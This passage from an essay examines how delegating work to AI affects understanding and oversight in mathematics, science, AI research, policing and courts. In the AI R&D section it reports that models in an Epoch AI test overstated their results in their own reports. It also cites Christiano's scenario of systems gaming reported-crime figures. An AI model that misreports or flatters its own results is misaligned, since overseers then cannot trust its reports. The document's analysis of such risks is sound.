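| Explanations | Readable accounts on request, not always reliable | The number of people who follow the argument |
| Trained people | Tutoring, but also ready-made answers | Practice on problems that a beginner could solve |
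| Choice of topics | Suggestions, and quick tests of whether a problem is easy | Work on questions that do not suit AI |

AI already produces more mathematics than mathematicians can easily absorb. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), a language model can produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help. At that rate, one copy running continuously would produce about 8,800 results a year, while a mathematician who needed a week to digest each one would get through about fifty. In January 2026, Jeremy Avigad, who works on computer-checked proof at Carnegie Mellon University, was still telling audiences that AI had made no substantial difference to mathematics. By November, in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he was describing journals overwhelmed by AI-generated work. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose a contribution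 from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

### Two results and what people did with them

Two AI results from autumn 2026 show how much the follow-up matters. The first concerns matrix multiplication, a way of combining two grids of numbers. Computers use it constantly, including to run AI models. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two grids with n rows and n columns. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2.

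In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, which means that the number of steps grows as n^2.25 for square matrices with n rows. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The standard method grows as n³. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. Real programs may gain far less, because the exponent leaves out constant factors that can be enormous.

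OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Someone who trusts Lean's checking program no longer needs to trust OpenAI or its model, but does need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk about a future in which mathematics stalls, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) points to cases where formal and English statements already differ in ways that readers may miss. Litt expects AI to get good at formalizing statements correctly, but worries that people will be able to trust the statements in a paper more than its ideas. A Lean check also doesn't explain why the exponent is 9/4, which is probably what someone who had expected 2 would most want to know.

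Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method. This adds some confidence, but the main benefit is that people outside OpenAI now know a way to prove it, unless they too left the work to AI. They can explain the method to students and may recognize another problem it could solve.

The second result refuted two assumptions about how many steps certain problems require. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps or more, and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had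 produced the original proof, and Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The gain in speed is negligible. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n². But computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot be solved much faster either, and they now have to work out which of those conclusions still hold. Knowing only that the assumptions are false would not help them much. A simpler proof makes it easier to see which step refutes the assumptions and whether the same step might refute others.

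Strengthening a proof is also good evidence of understanding, since it is hard to improve an argument without knowing which part of it limits the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had long experience in the field, and had together held an earlier record for fast matrix multiplication, set before AI could do such work. In this respect they resembled the former manual operators in Bainbridge's automated plants, who had learned their skills before automation.

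### The Fields medalists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited other mathematicians to sign, and more than 7,200 people signed within five days.

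The Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) quotes their argument that solving them "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. A company that wants to show off its model can stop at the solution. The medalists complain that companies have rushed out announcements without drawing out the new ideas or citing earlier work. They do not ask for a halt, and they accept that AI could speed up real understanding.

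The Fields medalists also worry about training. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), reports their view that students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources. A supervisor who sets a student a problem often cares less about the answer than about the skills the student develops by working on it.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who did not sign, gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. He probably started by taking the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that repeating this procedure for any power always ends in a constant. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it in class years later.

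Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration, but explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and does not want to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong.

In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Terence Tao worries that AI is mining good open problems, which he describes as a resource nobody can renew. Gowers's story suggests that a solved problem can still teach a beginner who doesn't look up the answer, since Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years before Gowers tried it. A shortage of open problems would hurt professional researchers more, because journals and universities rarely reward anyone for solving a problem that has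 already been solved.

Others think the medalists should have looked harder at their own institutions. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities have judged people by their publications for decades. He finds it strange to build a system that rewards output and then blame machines for producing it. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics rather than keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

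Doğan's criticism is persuasive because the old rewards do damage even when no AI company is involved. A university that hires by counting papers gives its staff a reason to generate as many as possible with AI. Litt calls this playing a slot machine for conjectures, since a researcher can have a model choose the problem, solve it and check the answer without learning anything. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because a rival could take a few of their ideas and have a model finish it first. Tao similarly reports that even a rumour that someone is working on a question can set off a large AI effort to solve it. Students would then lose the conversations that used to teach them what experienced researchers find interesting.

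The habit of rewarding only the first proof also discourages explanation. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger colleague would, but he concludes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up. AI companies could have this effect on thousands of results at once. People will probably still explain the proofs of famous problems. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis recalls imagining an AI laboratory that proves the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, and mathematicians have good reason to study that proof, but few will study the proof of an unremarkable result that a model produced in an hour.

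### Can AI supply the understanding too?

Mathematicians already use AI to learn as well as to prove theorems. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Baker describes using it to prepare teaching notes, summarize recent work and prove new theorems. Najib Idrissi, who teaches at Université Paris Cité, has models explain unfamiliar mathematics to him. If AI can explain every paper in a field, human understanding of that field could end up greater than before. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt expects an explosion of new mathematics and argues that it will create more need for mathematicians than ever, provided that people still want to understand the answers.

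Explanations are harder to check than proofs, though, because Lean can verify a formal proof but not the English account that a model writes beside it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find the flaw and then reading the argument critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as a vote, because their errors are not independent. This works for someone who can already judge the argument, but a beginner may not be able to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one. Zhu and colleagues caution that people can find an explanation satisfying even when it is false.

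In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on results that hardly anyone fully understands. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Many people contributed to the proof, which runs to thousands of pages, and researchers use the result without having read the whole proof. Nguyen sees AI proofs as the next step in the same progression and compares them to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without the skills that sailors once needed.

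The classification supports his case in one respect. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but it contained a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, in a work of more than 1,000 pages. A computer check might have exposed the gap much sooner. But whoever wrote each part of that proof understood it at the time, and others could write to them with questions, whereas an AI proof may contain parts that nobody has ever understood.

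Zhu and colleagues argue that a community understands a subject if its members know different parts of it, can find and question each other, and can replace the people who leave. This standard is more realistic than expecting one person to understand everything. By this standard, mathematicians could understand a great many AI proofs as a community, as long as enough people specialize in explaining them. Scientists can also understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the AI model that helped them study it. For example, a chemist can learn from a model that a certain bond makes a material brittle without tracing the model's calculations, provided that experiments confirm it.

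Universities would have to pay for that work, but they now pay mostly for new results. Etingof and Gerovitch propose giving papers less weight in hiring and giving more to talks, discussion and oral examinations, where candidates must show they understand the subject. They expect AI to push the profession towards judgment and communication and away from competing to be first. The proposal is sensible but would take far more time. A committee can count a hundred applicants' papers in an afternoon, while talking to each applicant for an hour would take two and a half working weeks.

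### Experiments and the choice of topics

Outside mathematics, no program can confirm that a result is correct, so scientists have more to lose if they understand less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that science could come to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions to which scientists who rely on AI may be prone:

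- Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well. A model might predict which patients will relapse, for instance, while their doctors still have no idea why.
- They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. A psychologist who replaces human volunteers with a language model can study what people would write, but not how they behave in a crowd.
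- They may treat a model as neutral, although its data and design reflect the choices of the people who made it.

Messeri and Crockett supported the warning with research on how people think and work together, but did not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. Two later studies provide some evidence of what AI has changed.

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. Google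 sells AI, but it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlog.

AI can speed up research and still leave a growing backlog of untested ideas. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, so its backlog grew by two. With AI it has twenty ideas and tests ten, so the backlog grows by ten a month, and the choice of what to test matters much more. If the laboratory also uses AI to rank the ideas, its scientists would be like a commander who sees only the targets that software has selected. They might never learn about a promising idea ranked fifteenth.

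Some evidence also suggests that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower and 22% less engagement among scientists with each other's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data. Each scientist may then benefit from a choice that leaves the field less varied.

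Scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the more productive ones may have adopted it first. A narrowing of 5% is also modest, and the data go back to 1980, so they include many older methods that worked only with large datasets. Today's general models can help with subjects that have little data, and might widen the range again.

Mathematics gives an early indication that they may not. Litt mentions three groups that produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the result. Companies have also repeated each other's discoveries, apparently because their models can solve the same problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that researchers may favour questions because they suit AI and not because they matter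 for understanding (reproduced in New Savanna, 2026). That would disadvantage anyone who does not use AI or cannot get access to it.

### Research on AI itself

Delegating work to AI may speed up research in fields such as biology. In AI research, it may also produce better AI, which can then take over more of the researchers' work. Delegation in this field could therefore speed up automation that would otherwise be gradual.

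For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, used some of Anthropic's internal data to study how much the company's AI research had sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that few people outside the company can examine why its research has sped up.

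*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that AI is much weaker at finding new ideas. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it.

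The two findings are compatible, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Epoch AI tested invention. They also suggest how a slow acceleration could become a fast one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI research project takes 100 days, half for writing and running code and half for deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, and even instant coding would only cut it to 50. If AI then makes the other half ten times faster too, the project takes 10 days. The first change makes research less than twice as fast, and the second makes it another five and a half times faster. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then a very large one, once AI can do the work that had been limiting the overall pace.

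Whether the process then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the next takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and so on, so the whole series fits within two years. If each generation requires 2.2 times as much work as the last, it takes 10% longer to build despite the faster research, and progress slows down. Computer chip shortages and experiments that can't be sped up could also slow progress. METR's estimate shows that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not which of these paths the company is on.

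Epoch AI's result may also soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also reported that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, although this progress is harder to measure.

As AI does more of the research, laboratories will depend more on people who can judge that research. Both models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their reports, so a manager who read only those would have thought the research had gone better than it had. The people who develop tools to read AI models and reveal their faults face the same problem if they delegate that research to AI, because a flattering report could hide flaws in the tools.

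*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) shows that a competent check of AI agents' research requires people who have done the research themselves. In the experiment, agents worked on two research questions that people had already studied in work not yet published, and did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally studied the questions reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. They knew what a good answer looked like because they had worked on the same questions themselves.

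## Policing

Police officers write most of the records that courts, journalists and their own superiors use to judge police work. An officer decides where to drive, whom to suspect and whom to stop, then writes the report that explains why. AI is now used in all of these tasks. If software suggests the suspect and also drafts the arrest report, anyone who later reviews the arrest may have little evidence that did not come from software.

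### Who does what

For each task, the table lists one or two systems that police used in 2025 or 2026 and the stage of delegation each has reached.

| Task | System | What people still do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to patrol | ResourceRouter, which suggests areas for each shift | Supervisors accept or change the plan | Approval |
| Whom to suspect | Clearview AI, which finds similar faces in online photographs | Detectives are supposed to look for other evidence | Approval |
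| Whom to suspect | Palantir's software in several German states, which links police databases | Analysts decide what the links mean | Drafting |
| Whom to stop | Drones that reach emergency calls before officers, as in Chula Vista, California | A pilot watches the video and officers decide what to do | Mostly unaided |
| What to write down | Axon's Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a report | The officer edits and signs it | Approval |
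| What to tell courts and the public | Microsoft Copilot, which West Midlands Police used for research | Commanders approve the document | Approval |

A police force can move to a later stage of automation without changing its rules. If a detective arrests someone on a facial recognition match alone, the first person to weigh the evidence may be whoever hears the suspect's objection, as in the exceptions stage. Linked databases can also show the same piece of evidence twice, as the combined screen could in military targeting.

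Drones leave more of the judgment to people. A drone might show that a reported gun is a phone before an armed officer arrives. It also films everyone it passes, and if a police force later lets software interpret the video, it would be delegating judgment as well as flying.

### The patrol feedback loop

Software that predicts crime learns from recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police already are. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a week. Victims report 40 in each district, and each patrol discovers 3 more. A force with 20 patrols happens to start with 11 in A and 9 in B, and each week its software moves one patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

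| Week | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 82 | 58 |
| 7 | 17 | 3 | 91 | 49 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

By the tenth week, the records show two and a half times as much crime in A, although the districts are still identical. A commander who checked the software against those records would conclude that the software was right.

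The loop depends on how the software allocates patrols and which crimes it counts. If it divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, victims' reports would shrink the gap between the two districts by more than half each week. If it counted only crimes that patrols discover, as with most drug offences, the split would stay at 11 to 9. If it counted only crimes that victims report, it would count 40 in each district and favour neither. In real districts, reports may not reflect crime equally well, because people who distrust the police report less.

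Evaluations of predictive policing have mostly measured its effect on crime, and their results differ. In a Los Angeles field trial published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, found that patrols following the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols following human analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. A RAND trial of different software in Shreveport, Louisiana, published in 2014, found no significant effect on property crime, but the districts did not follow the programme consistently.

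In 2023 The Markup, a news outlet, compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that people later reported, and fewer than 100 matched. The software could still have done better than chance, because each prediction covered a small area during one shift, when crime is rare. If a patrol scared off a burglar, the prediction would also count as wrong. None of these studies shows whether a feedback loop developed. Any loop should have been weaker because PredPol relied mainly on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft.

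### Less crime, or fewer reports

Recorded crime can also mislead a force in the other direction if its leaders are rewarded for keeping the figure low. *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano's 2019 essay on how people could gradually lose control to AI, includes "Reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime" among its examples of easily measured goals that stand in for harder ones. Christiano expects law enforcement first to lower complaints and make people say they feel safer, and eventually to do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

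Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. A youth programme would prevent 100 crimes, which would cut reports from 500 to 450. A longer online crime-reporting form would prevent none, but would discourage enough victims to cut the reporting rate to 40%, leaving 400 reports. Software that tested both and kept whichever lowered reported crime more would choose the form. The force would then record a 20% fall in crime, even if nobody intended a cover-up.

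Police figures understated crime even without AI. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales failed to record about 19% of the crimes people reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between recorded and actual crime, because it can test far more ways to improve a number than any police chief could. People can still detect the gap with a measure the force doesn't control, such as a survey that asks a random sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime.

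### Arrests after a face match

A face search of a large database will often find innocent people. Suppose police search 10 million photographs, and one innocent person in a million looks enough like the suspect to count as a match. The search then returns about ten innocent people, plus the culprit if the database includes them. The closest match is more likely to be the culprit than the others are, but with a blurred image from a shop camera, the closest match can easily be the wrong person. A match is therefore only a reason to investigate someone, and many police policies treat it that way.

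Some police forces have treated a facial recognition match as proof. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on a match without other evidence. *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests* reports that the Post had detailed enough records from only 23 departments, so the 15 were nearly two-thirds of those it could assess. In most of the cases, officers had not collected basic information such as alibis. The text of the investigation in the AI Incident Database includes a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

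The case of a Florida man named Dillon suggests that police can give a facial recognition match more weight than better evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, relying on the match even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. He was later cleared and is suing. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident, and that the officer left this out of the warrant application. If that is true, the officer discarded one automated system's evidence of Dillon's innocence in favour of another system's guess, and the judge who signed the warrant could not consider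 the licence-plate search.

Showing the match to a witness does not necessarily reveal whether it is correct. The software selects people for their resemblance to the culprit, so if police put a lookalike in a photo line-up, the witness may well choose that person. The witness's choice does not independently confirm the match, because both rest on the same likeness.

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Lipps, an innocent 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

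The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches. Nobody knows the error rate, though 14 is few compared with the number of searches police run, and the software has also helped to identify guilty people. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it, and an innocent defendant who pleads guilty will probably never appear on the ACLU's list.

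### Reports written by AI

An officer using Axon's Draft One enters a few details about the incident, and a language model drafts a report from the body camera's audio. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes and signs it. Axon promoted the product with one officer's claim of spending 82% less time on paperwork. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, where reports had taken an average of 55 minutes. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then compared 755 reports. An 82% saving would have been about 45 minutes per report, and the trial was designed to detect a saving of 10 minutes. The researchers found no significant difference in the time officers took to write reports.

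Other results vary. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED, but the comparison was not randomized, so officers may have used the software for simpler incidents. Police in Anchorage stopped using it after three months because they found no significant time savings, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Manchester trial used a model from 2024, and today's may be faster, but a faster model would not by itself reduce the time officers need to check a draft.

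About half of the officers who used the tool in Manchester nevertheless believed that it saved them time. Matthew Barter, a Manchester officer who helped run the trial, explains in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, "It's a lot less thinking to do." A department that relied on its officers' impressions would probably have bought the software, and most departments have no AI experts to test such claims, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

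Ian Adams, who led the trial, and his colleagues then asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 of its reports without telling them that 20 came from Draft One. The supervisors were no better than chance at identifying the AI reports. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy but approved them as often as the others, about 22% of the time. They also approved AI reports that they considered less complete, a predictable fault in software that works only from an incident's audio.

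The accuracy result needs to be replicated. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 3.8%, but the researchers tested six aspects of quality, and six unrelated tests would have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. All six ratings favoured the reports that officers wrote, but the same supervisors gave all six, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent ratings would be. The supervisors also judged how accurate a report seemed, without comparing it with the video.

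Obvious errors in AI-drafted police reports matter least. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) points out that nobody would approve such a report, but a reviewer could easily miss the difference between a suspect who reached toward his waistband and one who reached into it.

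### The officer's own memory

Only the officer can catch many of these errors, but reading the draft may weaken the officer's memory of the event. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired their memory of the incident. Asking people to look for errors, or showing them body-camera footage, largely prevented this, although Spearing and colleagues call the protection partial in a conference abstract. An officer who was at an incident may remember it better than these participants, who had only read about it.

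A correct draft can also cause problems if the officer cannot confirm it from memory. Murphy and O'Brien describe an Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft included a fact he did not remember hearing (*Cops are using AI to write reports*, 2024). The detail might help solve the case, but if the software had misheard it, he might not have noticed.

Writing a report also makes officers work out what they know. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams argues that people remember a report they wrote better than one they only reviewed. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, adds that investigators who write up a case have to ask how they know each fact, and whether it came from a single informant with an agenda. He fears that an officer under cross-examination a year later will answer, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

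Adams suggests that police keep the tools, but that officers begin with their own notes or dictation, let the model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* proposed a similar safeguard for body cameras, called clean reporting, in which officers write what they remember before they watch the footage and add to the report afterwards. Both methods preserve the officer's own account, but take up time the software was supposed to save.

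Departments may start cautiously and then relax. Boulder, Colorado, first used Draft One for minor incidents. Its police chief told the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, that prosecutors were impressed with the reports, so officers now use Draft One for everything, including a sexual assault case. He has seen no problems, but the blind test is a reason for caution, since experienced supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-drafted and passed them at the same rate as the others.

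### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. A local safety advisory group accepted the recommendation on 16 October. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider on 24 October. The report cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

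Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, presented the preliminary official findings on the case in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The chief constable told him the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it a hallucination, meaning a plausible invention by an AI model. The chief constable also told Parliament the force had not used AI, but later admitted in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

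The invented match was not in the briefing behind the group's original advice, although some coverage blamed the AI error for the ban. Cooke did not attribute the report's other errors to AI. The report listed 5,000 Dutch officers as deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. It also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

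Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment. AI added one convenient falsehood to a report that already contained human exaggerations. Intelligence normally goes through a dedicated unit, which might have caught the falsehood, but some of the material bypassed that unit and the intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report. Senior officers still approved the report. The force later paused its use of Copilot (*West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*, The Jewish Chronicle).

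### Human discretion and human records

The same case shows how poor human records can be. An officer took handwritten notes at a meeting with the Dutch police, turned them into an email and threw the originals away. Nobody recorded the meeting, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had said. An AI transcript would probably have helped.

Police officers can let a frightened teenager off with a warning or excuse a driver who is speeding to a hospital. An automatic system can do neither unless someone has written the exception into its rules, and the Dutch traffic fines showed how hard it can be to restore such leniency. But officers do not exercise discretion equally. In a 2020 study of about 100 million American traffic stops, Emma Pierson and colleagues found that black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when it is harder to see a driver's race,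 which suggests bias in the daytime stops. A camera that fines every speeding driver would avoid that bias in choosing whom to stop, although people still decide where to put the camera.

Software could also make police decisions easier to audit by recording which officer ran a search, what it returned and what the officer changed. The supplier and the buyer decide whether it does. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One deleted its first draft once the officer closed the window. An Axon manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without that draft, nobody can tell whether the officer or the model introduced a mistake, or how often officers sign a draft unchanged.

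Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, also objects that a company selling both report software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe its equipment. Stanley does not show that any company has acted on this incentive. Retaining drafts would make it easier to check whether one has.

### Disclosure, drafts and corroboration

A California law signed in October 2025 requires every page of an AI-assisted police report to disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. California's *Penal Code section 13663* also requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with an audit trail that names the person who used the AI. The trail must also identify any footage the AI used, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial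 Intelligence (AI)*. Only Utah required disclosure earlier, according to the Kiowa County Press's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*.

The label matters because supervisors cannot recognize AI reports by reading them. The retained drafts could be even more useful, since a department could compare them with the signed versions and count how many officers changed nothing, though the law does not require this. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have gone further and refused AI reports altogether. Use is still growing elsewhere. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but increasing number of Michigan departments that have adopted the software, and a county prosecutor who urges caution.

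The most important rule for face recognition is corroboration, which means that police must have independent evidence before making an arrest. Under a policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a match alone does not justify an arrest or a search warrant. According to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy. One of its detectives arrested Osorio for cheque fraud after a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports an officer's testimony that a man's arrest in Reno had required corroboration and that there was none.

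In November 2026, a federal judge gave the Kentucky rule more force by holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to grant the detective immunity from Osorio's lawsuit (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Reviewers usually have more to fear from overruling a machine than from agreeing with it. The risk of personal liability could reverse that for detectives, but only where the suspect learns about the match. In Cleveland, police applied for a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. The ACLU of Ohio reports that the trial judge later excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

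## Courts

Courts usually have to give public reasons for their decisions, and the losing side can challenge those reasons before another judge. Courts are therefore more likely than armies or police forces to notice when AI has misled them. But this safeguard depends on judges doing their own thinking and on there being enough of them to hear appeals.

### A case from filing to appeal

Courts already use AI at almost every stage of a case, though rarely at every stage of the same one.

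| Stage | Example of AI use | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | India's Supreme Court is adopting AI for registry work | Staff accept or reject the papers |
| Summary | A British tax judge had AI summarize the documents | The judge decides how much of the original to read |
| Research | An English appeal judge asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law | The judge checks the law |
| Fact-finding | A South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments | The judge decides whom to believe |
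| Decision | Some American courts use scores that predict reoffending | The judge sets the bail or sentence |
| Reasons | Brazil's Supreme Court has a tool that drafts parts of judgments | The judge edits and signs |
| Appeal | Brazil's Supreme Court has used software to group similar appeals | Judges decide the appeal |

According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, tax judge McNall used AI when deciding whether the tax authority must disclose certain documents. The case was unusually suitable for this because both sides had set out their whole argument in writing and nobody's honesty was in question. McNall told the parties about the AI and described the weighing of their arguments as "entirely mine".

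Using AI after the decision carries less risk. julia507's *AI in the family courts* describes a case in which a judge ruled on how a baby's skull was fractured, then used AI to write simpler summaries for parents with learning difficulties. Every advocate in the case found them useful.

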